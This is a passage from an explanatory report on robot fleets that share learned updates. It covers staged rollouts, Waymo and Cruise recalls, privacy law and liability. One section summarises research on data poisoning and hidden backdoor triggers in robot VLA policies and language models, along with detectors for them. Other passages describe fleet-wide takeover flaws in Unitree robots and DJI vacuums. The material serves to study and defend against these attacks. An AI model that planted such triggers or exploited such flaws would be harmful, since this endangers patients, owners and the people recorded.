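4. The other robots receive it in batches.

Engineers also need a version record, which lists the software each robot was running and when. Without one, they cannot tell whether the robots that blocked a fire door on Tuesday had the new version. The record also lets engineers roll the robots back to an earlier version. A rollback removes the good changes in an update along with the bad one, and it cannot undo an injury the update has already caused.

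Small trials are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 robot-days, the chance of seeing it at least once in n robot-days is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

| Robot-days in the trial | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Ten robots working for ten days would therefore miss the fault about nine times in ten. For a 95% chance of catching it, they would have to work for 300 days, and by then the developers would probably want to replace the version under test. A hundred robots could do it in a month, but any fault in the new version would then be on all hundred of them.

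Even 3,000 robot-days are only enough if the trial resembles ordinary work. A trial of driverless cars during the school holidays would hardly test how they behave around school buses, however far they drove. Somebody also has to notice the fault, which is easy if a robot falls down the stairs and much harder if it takes needless detours.

Speed works against all this. The near-immediate updates in AgiBot's *SOP* system leave no time for a trial of this size.

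### When a repair breaks something else

An update that teaches the intended lesson perfectly can still make robots lose earlier skills. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can happen when a neural network trains on new examples, because the network uses many of the same weights for different skills.

A policy with only two weights can show the effect. Suppose it decides how many minutes to wait behind a bed:

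wait = w₁ + w₂ × east

Here "east" is 1 in the east corridor and 0 elsewhere. At first w₁ is 4 and w₂ is 0, so the robot waits four minutes everywhere. Then a nurse forbids waiting in the east corridor, and engineers train the policy on that one correction. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, because both contributed equally to the error, and stops when w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −2. The robot now waits 2 − 2 = 0 minutes in the east corridor, but its wait in every other corridor has also dropped to two minutes, even though the nurse's correction applied only to the east corridor.

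If the engineers had included examples from the other corridors, training would have settled on 4 and −4, which is right in both places. Mixing old examples with new ones, as *SOP* does, is therefore a common remedy. Another is to make it costly to change weights that matter to earlier skills:

L = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new examples, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. A large λ protects the old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

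Neither remedy is certain to work, so engineers still need regression tests. Those tests can find damage only in the situations they include, and engineers have to repeat them because a robot may handle the same case differently each time. A version that fails a case 5% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row about 36% of the time.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Driverless taxis are the best-documented robot fleets, partly because American companies report safety defects to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns all its cars and can change the software on every one.

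In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move.

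The features for giving way existed before the fault, which appeared only when the predictions changed. Waymo's account describes a clear case of an update to one part of a system damaging behaviour that depended on another part, though it does not suggest catastrophic forgetting.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
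| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to issue a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. By the time of the recall, every car already had the new software, so no car had to go to a garage. Version records let Waymo trace the fault to one release and identify every car running it.

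Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. Other incidents suggest additional causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. An email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that by 24 November NHTSA knew of 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone.

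### Violations after the fix

The violations continued, and the Austin district counted five between 5 and 20 November, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

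In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. That is unsurprising after such a short trial, because if a car wrongly passed a bus in 1% of encounters, Waymo would need about 300 realistic encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

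At least one violation involved a human mistake, described in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles during the same stop. Waiting was correct, and requesting help arguably was too. A fix to the car's driving software could not correct the assistant's answer, and a fleet trained on such answers would learn the mistake.

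The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that the company refused. Waymo argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

The figures from Austin do not settle that argument, because they don't show how often Waymo's cars and other vehicles met a stopped bus. Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 violations the district issued, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic. Austin's police also noted that about 98% of those who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's repeat violations are hard to compare with that figure, since a fleet of many cars meets far more buses than one driver does. The more serious problem is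 that the violations continued after a correction had reached every car.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of that time, but if Waymo's claim is right, the cars have probably improved a good deal.

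### Construction zones and floods in 2026

The clearest examples of common-mode failure came on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described five events on 19 April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained that the cars might not recognise the zone, or might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

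Independent faults would rarely produce seven such events in one region on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, then recalled all 3,871 cars able to drive on freeways without a driver and updated them between 16 and 29 June. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November, and that the company attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The new encounters may have had a different cause, but the June update had not solved the whole problem.

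The best evidence in these records for sending a lesson to every robot comes from a flood in April. An empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 driverless cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding.

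Waymo could act so quickly because it limited the situations in which its cars were allowed to drive and left teaching them the missing skill for later. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that floods in November led to traffic backups involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, and that the company then suspended its whole service there before further storms. A restriction can keep a fleet out of a situation it handles badly, but the fleet then does less work.

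### Cruise's recall and a very rare fault

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a software fault too rare for any ordinary trial to catch. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but also hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her forward when it should have stayed where it was.

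Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the software. After searching old driving records and running simulations, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, a trial would need roughly 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one such collision. 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would take between ten months and almost nine years to cover that distance.

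Simulation and regression tests are more useful than road trials for such cases, if someone thinks to test the situation. Cruise put the corrected software on its supervised test cars first and kept its driverless cars off the road until those cars had the update. Regulators had meanwhile revoked its permit, and the company eventually closed the service.

### San Francisco's power cut

Robots that depend on the same people can also fail at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). But so many cars asked for confirmation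 at once that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

Suppose assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 60, so no car has to wait. If a power cut raises the number to 120, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour it holds 1,200 requests, and a car that joins it must wait 12 minutes, so the fleet as a whole stops working even if each request is sensible.

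GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. San Francisco's mayor messaged Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

The delivery robot stops and calls for help by default, so a hospital would need to know what happens if all its robots call at once, especially during a power cut, when nurses have the least time to answer.

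### Whether the cars crash less than people do

These failures need to be weighed against the crashes that the cars avoid. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, then divided the total by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. They calculated human crash rates for the same cities and for similar vehicles and roads.

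Waymo's rates were significantly lower than human drivers' for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

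This is strong evidence of a large benefit, but it has limits. The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. Human crash rates rely on police records, which miss some minor crashes. The distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, since Americans drive tens of millions of miles for each person killed. The study also ended before the faulty August release and the construction-zone failures. Crash rates leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car passing a school bus or delaying a fire engine.

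Confidence intervals for crash rates usually treat crashes as independent, but when vehicles share software, one bad update could cause a group of crashes. A fleet's good record up to January is therefore a less reliable guide to its safety after the next release than the same number of miles would be to the future safety of unrelated human drivers.

More recent evidence comes from a single crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school. She had minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to the company's model. If the model is right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driving cautiously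 enough for a street near a school.

None of this isolates the effect of sharing lessons, because Waymo's cars also have better sensors than people, never get tired and follow a policy that engineers have refined for years. Measuring that effect would require comparing them with identical cars that each learned alone, and no company runs such a fleet.

### When the connection fails or the copy is old

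The San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. A robot that loses its connection cannot ask for help or find out whether the fleet has learned something since its last update. It therefore needs to know how old each part of its copy is and when to stop relying on it. A hospital might set limits like these:

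| What the robot has stored | How long to rely on it | What to do after that |
|---|---|---|
| "A bed is blocking the east corridor" | Ten minutes | Go and look |
| Permission to push a particular bed | That bed, at that moment | Ask again |
| A ban on entering a ward | Until someone lifts it | Keep obeying it |
| The movement policy | One week | Finish the delivery, then return to base |

Obeying an old ban could delay urgent medicines, so a robot carrying them should give staff time to collect them by hand.

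The limits must not create a common-mode failure. If every robot stops the moment it loses contact with the server, one broken network cable will stop the whole fleet, possibly in front of fire doors. It is better for a disconnected robot to cut back in steps. It could first avoid unfamiliar routes and any pushing, then slow down, and finally park in an alcove that staff chose in advance. If the delivery robot asks a nurse a question and nobody answers within two minutes, it should also back away to the alcove rather than wait behind the bed.

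When a robot reconnects, it should check for bans and a newer policy before taking another job. Its uploaded records should include the policy version it was using, so that engineers don't attribute an old policy's errors to a new one. The robots should also reconnect at slightly different times, or 1,000 simultaneous downloads may bring the network down again.

### When sending a lesson to everyone is worth the risk

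The sixth premise holds if right lessons prevent more harm than wrong ones cause. Let p be the chance that a lesson is wrong, b the harm that a right lesson prevents on each robot and c the harm that a wrong one causes. Sending it to every robot at once is worthwhile when:

(1 − p)b > pc

If a wrong lesson does nine times as much harm as a right one prevents, sharing lessons reduces harm on average only when fewer than one in ten is wrong. Suppose a right lesson prevents one unit of harm per robot. If exactly one lesson in ten were wrong, sending a lesson to 1,000 robots would, on average, prevent 900 units of harm and cause 900.

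Staged release can change that balance. Suppose 50 robots try each lesson first, and the trial catches 90% of the wrong ones. The average harm falls from 900 units to about 130, while most of the benefit remains, minus whatever is lost to the delay. But if the trial catches only 9.5% of the wrong lessons, as with the fault that appears once in 1,000 robot-days, the harm falls only to about 820. Sharing a lesson with every robot is therefore much safer when its mistakes would show up quickly than when they would be rare and severe.

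How soon to send a lesson also depends on whether it forbids an action or teaches a new one. A hospital could reasonably send "Don't push occupied beds" to every robot the same evening, since a ban that is too broad usually only delays some deliveries. A new technique for pushing beds should go through a long trial first, because robots that haven't learned it can always ask a porter to move the bed.

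## False data, intruders and private recordings in the shared store

False data can enter the shared store by accident, as when a robot with a worn wheel overestimates the length of a corridor and uploads the figure. Somebody may also plant false data on purpose, or break in and take control of the robots. Privacy is a separate problem, because even an accurate recording can harm the person it shows, such as a sleeping patient.

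### Honest mistakes and the median

Even a low error rate matters when a robot uses several entries at once. If 1% of entries are wrong and the robot retrieves ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Entries from one robot may also share an error. The robot with the worn wheel will mismeasure every corridor it visits, and its repeated measurements will agree.

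Robust aggregation means combining reports so that a few bad ones cannot change the result much. Suppose five robots report how many seconds the fire door in the side passage takes to open: 10, 11, 9, 10 and 100. The mean is 28, which is far from every report. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 10. If the last robot had reported 1,000 seconds, the mean would be 208 and the median would still be 10.

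Taking the median works only while the bad reports are in the minority. Someone who controls three of the five robots can set the median to any number they like.

The 100 seconds may also be true. Perhaps four robots used the door by day and the fifth came at night, when a guard has to release the door. A fleet that discards unusual reports will lose some rare but true lessons, which are the ones a robot is least likely to learn for itself. The store should therefore set unusual reports aside for checking.

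To help with this, each robot signs its records digitally with a secret key, and the store checks the signature with the matching public key. The check shows which robot's key signed a record and whether anyone has changed the record since. It does not show that the record is true, but engineers can look at the same robot's other reports. If all the robot's times are ten times too long, its clock is probably faulty.

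The store could also send a second robot to the same door at the same hour. If that robot also waits 100 seconds, the store can add "at night" to the entry. Repeating the test takes little effort for a door, but it is unacceptable for a report that pushing a bed pulled out a drip. Two robots with the same faulty software may also make the same mistake.

A person could review the report instead. A porter might know about the guard and settle the question in a minute. If 2% of reports are unusual, a fleet that uploads 1,000 a day needs 20 daily reviews, which is manageable, but a fleet that uploads 100,000 a day needs 2,000.

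### Planted data and hidden triggers

Training data such as videos of a robot at work is harder to protect than numbers such as opening times, because videos have no median. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the resulting policy misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, which leaves the policy working normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain word or object. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they do not include the trigger.

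Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real robot arm that moved a Lego brick to a target. They trained a small VLA on 320 clean recordings, and trained other versions with one or three poisoned recordings added. With three poisoned recordings, the robot failed all 90 attempts in which the trigger was present, holding a fixed pose instead of moving the brick. Without the trigger, it succeeded about half the time, much like the unpoisoned version, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect anything.

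With the trigger present, one poisoned recording reduced the success rate from 27.8% to 6.7%. The baseline is 27.8% because the trigger lowered success even in the version with no poisoned data. The study covers one task and one model. It measured the normal success rate from only 30 attempts per version, so it could have missed a moderate drop in that rate.

It is unclear whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of records. Bühler and Schutera cite work on language models in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If robot policies work the same way, adding more clean data will not weaken the attack.

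A backdoor can also make a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *AttackVLA* (2025) noted that earlier attacks on VLAs could not do this and presented one that could. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, did it by poisoning only 1% of the training data. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts when the trigger was present, and its normal task in 95.2% when it was not. Such an attack may be harder to notice than one that stops a robot in a corridor, because the robot keeps moving smoothly even if it is delivering medicines to the wrong room.

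Attackers can sometimes do harm without altering the recordings. *BadVLA* (2025) considers an attacker who can interfere with training, which is a risk when a company pays someone else to train its policy. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes tampering with the object models used in simulation. A policy could still pass its simulated tests with the altered object, then do worse with the correct one. Performance fell for every object tested, though by varying amounts. The label on a simulated entry should therefore also record where its object models came from.

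### Catching a trigger while the robot works

Defences have had mixed results. *State Backdoor* (2026) tested an attack on five VLAs, and neither of two common defences stopped it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, try to remove the trigger from the camera image as the robot works. Their system finds parts of the image that attract abnormal attention inside the network, hides them and reconstructs the image. They report far fewer successful attacks and little loss of normal performance, without retraining the policy.

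*TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns only from normal runs, so engineers don't need to know the trigger. One part learns what the VLA's internal representation of its inputs normally looks like. The other predicts how that representation changes from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm if either part finds too large a difference from normal.

The detector caught 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered runs for three kinds of attack on simulated tasks it had not seen, with false-alarm rates of 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% respectively. This is useful progress, but a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would have about 86 false alarms a day at the 8.6% rate, and about a quarter of attacks would go undetected at the 73.6% detection rate.

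The same work also cleaned poisoned policies by training each one to act with the trigger present as a copy of it did without the trigger. Success on the original tasks with the trigger present rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%. But this training needs examples that contain the trigger, so somebody has to find the trigger first.

Since detection is unreliable, it makes sense to control who can add training data. A hospital that uses signed records from its own robots is safer than one that downloads recordings from strangers. But signatures offer little protection if an intruder takes over a robot, because the robot will sign false records with its genuine key.

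### Shared keys in Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes four-legged robots and humanoids cheap enough for many laboratories to buy. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within range could take complete control of a Go2, B2, G1 or H1. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without further human help.

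All the affected robots used the same built-in encryption keys, a common-mode security failure that let anyone who extracted the keys from one robot use them on the others. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that firmware for all Unitree models came from the same original code.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and said it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, the company acknowledged that users had found "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It did not confirm every detail of the researchers' account.

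The robots also sent data to the manufacturer. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) monitored a G1 for ten minutes and found that it sent data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The data included battery levels, joint temperatures and which services were running. The researchers argue that this breaks European privacy law.

The researchers could not confirm that audio or video left the robot, although it had the software to stream both. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, an average of roughly 0.12 kilobits a second. They also measured about 1,000 kilobits a second going to the main server, and their paper does not explain the difference. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the paper calls the G1's security design the most mature its researchers had seen in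 a commercial robot, which is worrying for the rest of the industry.

In an earlier case, Unitree had not told buyers about a remote-access service. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether it was deliberate or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming" (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

### When the cloud gives out the key

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a later attack that, unlike the 2025 Bluetooth attack, needed Unitree's cloud. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the cloud would decrypt a G1's secret key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Combined with other flaws, this let him take control of a G1 from within Bluetooth range. One compromised robot could then attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

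Unitree handled this report better, adding an ownership check to its cloud by 6 August 2026 and paying Laflamme $5,000. The check protected every robot's key without requiring updates to the robots. The flaws in the robots' own software were harder to fix, and SC Media reported that nobody had publicly verified a corrected version for the G1 EDU by 27 August.

Attackers can also get in through software updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes how somebody could alter Unitree's updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's products as of 26 February 2026. In a fleet like the one in the proposal, an intruder who could also deliver such an update could replace the policy itself without poisoning any training data.

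Nguyen and colleagues separate the risks within a single robot from those that networking adds. An intruder could turn off one G1's collision detection even if it were the only robot in the building. Because the robots share keys and a cloud, breaking into the first makes it much easier to break into the next.

### Seven thousand vacuums and one owner's token

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. In February 2026 he used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. When he connected with his own token, a digital key that proves ownership of a device, he received responses from thousands of other people's vacuums.

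A reporter for The Verge watched Azdoufal do it, according to an account that Digitpatrox reposted as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages, which included serial numbers, the rooms each vacuum was cleaning and the obstacles it met. Using only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

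Azdoufal said he could also drive other vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. The reporter did not see this because DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration. Tom's Hardware reports in *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners* that he accessed 7,000 live camera feeds, which is more than the reporter witnessed.

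DJI confirmed that its servers had failed to check permissions properly and accepted that someone could in theory have watched live video. It said such access had been extremely rare and nearly all of it came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and found no evidence of misuse. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first.

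The vacuums encrypted their messages, but encryption protects a message only on its way to the server. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's server passed messages through channels and did not limit which channels a logged-in user could read. A hospital's shared store could have the same flaw if it checked that a robot belonged to the fleet but not which wards' records that robot was allowed to see.

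Because the whole fleet was connected, one missing check gave access to thousands of homes. The connection also let DJI repair the fault without its customers doing anything. But the first update, on 8 February, missed some servers, and DJI told The Verge that it had solved the problem half an hour before Azdoufal's demonstration. A second update on 10 February fixed those servers, although DroneXL reported that another vulnerability was still open a week later.

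DJI says the Romo holds certificates under three security standards. These may be worth having, but a hospital should also test whether someone logged in as one robot can get another robot's data.

### Who sees inside the home

Some people view home recordings as part of their job. In 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation into images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken in 2020. The images included a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent images to Scale AI, whose contract workers labelled objects in them so that the vacuums could learn to recognise furniture and other obstacles. Some workers then posted images in online groups.

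iRobot said that the vacuums were development models and that their users had agreed to send it video. But agreeing to help improve a vacuum is not the same as expecting a stranger in another country to see the result. A child or a visitor in the room may not have agreed to anything.

A remote operator sees the home live. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset could steer the robot through chores it could not yet do. The company said owners would approve these sessions and could mark areas as off limits or have people blurred. These controls help, but the operator still sees the rest of the home. The sessions also produce training data, so they expose the home again if the company keeps the recordings.

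Other companies record people instead of robots. Understanding AI describes a start-up, Shift, that offered free cleaning to New York apartments in May 2026. Its cleaners wore caps with cameras under the brims, and it planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Residents were effectively exchanging footage of their homes for the cleaning. Demand for such recordings is strong because the largest open collection of recordings of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours.

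### Sending updates instead of recordings

Federated learning trains a shared policy without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. It takes four steps:

1. A server sends the current policy to each participant, which could be a robot or a computer in a hospital.
2. Each participant trains the policy on its own recordings.
3. It returns the changed weights and keeps the recordings.
4. The server averages the results, sends out the new policy and repeats the process.

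The usual method gives each participant a say in proportion to its data:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / n

w_k is the value of a weight after participant k has trained, n_k is the number of training examples it used, and n is the total number. Suppose one hospital has 900 examples and ends with a weight of 4, while another has 100 and ends with 14. The new weight is (900 × 4 + 100 × 14) / 1,000 = 5. The smaller hospital has little influence, even if its corridors contain a danger that the larger one has never met.

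Policy merging combines policies trained separately, perhaps on different tasks. Simply averaging their weights can fail because two networks may store the same skill in different units. If the first unit in one network responds to doors and the first unit in the other responds to people, the averaged unit may do neither job well. Engineers can reorder the units so that similar ones line up, then average the weights.

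Lirui Wang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues tested this approach in 2023. They merged policies trained on 50 simulated manipulation tasks, and the merged policy did well on nearly all of them. Federated learning also looked promising on FLAME, a 2025 benchmark with more than 160,000 simulated demonstrations, but it had difficulties when participants' data differed. These results suggest that robots can learn together without pooling their recordings, but both tests were simulated and don't show how well this would work for hospital robots among patients.

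Federated learning does not always reduce the data a robot sends, since a large policy can be as large as several recordings. Training also needs a powerful computer, so it may be more practical for each hospital to train on its own server than for each robot to train on board.

### What an update can reveal or hide

Changes to a network's weights can carry information about the images that caused them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from shared weight updates. Reconstruction works best when an update comes from only a few images. Adding random noise to the updates makes reconstruction harder, but too much noise makes the policy worse.

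Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server. Suppose two hospitals want to send 4 and 14. They agree on a secret number, 50, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 54 and −36, which still add up to 18. Real systems use many participants because, with only two, either could learn the other's number by subtracting its own from the total.

If a server cannot read individual updates, it cannot take their median or detect that one hospital sent 1,000. Stronger privacy therefore makes planted data harder to catch. Engineers are developing ways to check hidden updates, such as proofs that each one lies within a set range, but a poisoned update may also fall within that range.

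Removing a recording's influence from a policy is also harder when several hospitals have trained the policy together. The surest remedy is to go back to a version from before the recording was used and train again without it, and every hospital would have to help.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person. That includes a face in a corridor video and a floor plan linked to an owner's account. An operator must have a legal basis for each use of the data and tell people what it collects and why. It must also collect only what it needs, store the data no longer than necessary and protect it.

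A video of a patient on a ward can easily reveal health information, which is subject to stricter rules. The GDPR forbids using such information unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. Using the video to help a robot deliver medicines may well count as providing care, but using it to train another hospital's robots is much harder to fit under that exception.

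The hospital would probably have to assess the risks before it started, since the recordings involve patients on a large scale. It must normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, and may also be liable for the harm. It must also meet extra conditions before sending recordings outside the EU. DJI, for example, said it stored data from European Romos on servers in the United States.

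People can ask for their data to be deleted, with some exceptions, but an operator can comply only if it knows where every copy is. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was. Thales sells data protection and may overstate the problem, but even if the true figure is somewhat higher, many organisations would struggle to delete every copy.

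A trained policy may count as personal data too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge each model by how likely it is that someone could extract information about a person from it. Federated learning therefore reduces a hospital's exposure but doesn't exempt the hospital from the GDPR.

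Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product a right to the data it generates. A hospital could obtain its robots' records and have the manufacturer send them to another company, subject to protections for trade secrets. The manufacturer needs a contract with the hospital to use data that is not personal. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where that is relevant and technically feasible.

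This should make it easier for a hospital to change the company that runs its store. But the right covers data from the robot, not everything a company develops from that data, so it probably does not extend to a trained policy. The Data Act also does not override the GDPR. The patient in the video is not the robot's user, and the hospital needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it can receive that video. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, so operators need to check the current text.

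### Keeping less in the store

The seventh premise, that operators can keep the store accurate and private, is most plausible for short written entries. An entry such as "Bed blocked the east corridor for four minutes, side passage clear" shows nobody's face, and a second robot can check it. The premise is much weaker for video and trained policies, because current detectors miss some hidden triggers and one patient's influence is hard to remove from a network.

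The Unitree and DJI cases both involved well-known mistakes with well-known remedies. Each robot should have its own key, and the server should check what each account is allowed to see. The cases show that a buyer cannot assume a large manufacturer has taken these precautions.

A hospital could set its robots to upload written entries by default and delete the video within a few days unless something went wrong. But the delivery robot most needs to improve at recognising a patient under a blanket, and recordings of real patients in bed are the most useful for that. Staff could lie in the beds instead, in different positions and lighting. The hospital would get fewer examples, and none of the frailest patients, but everyone in the recordings would have agreed to be recorded.

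## Who sets the rules and who is liable

A manufacturer may program the delivery robot to stop wherever it is unsure, while the hospital forbids it to stop in a doorway. Someone has to decide which rule applies, but that party may not be the one that has to pay compensation if a patient is hurt. For example, a hospital could write all the local rules for a robot while the manufacturer remains liable for any harm it causes.

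In *Cloud robotics law and regulation*, Fosch-Villaronga and Millard (2019) tried to bring together two fields of law that had developed separately. They pointed out that research on robot law concentrated on the machine and largely ignored the information processing behind it, while research on cloud computing rarely considered contact between people and machines. In a December 2019 fellowship policy paper, Fosch-Villaronga found no specific law for connected healthcare robots, only a "complex mosaic" of rules that might or might not apply. European law has changed a great deal since then, mostly on safety and liability, but it still barely covers who may give a robot orders.

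### Five parties with a claim to decide

| Party | Why it should have a say | Where its claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It knows the robot's brakes, weight and sensors, and hears about faults from every site | It has never seen this corridor |
| Owner, here the hospital | It runs the building and owes its patients care | It may not know which movements the robot can make safely |
| Operator, here the nurse or porter directing the robot | They can see what is happening now | They may not know why a rule exists |
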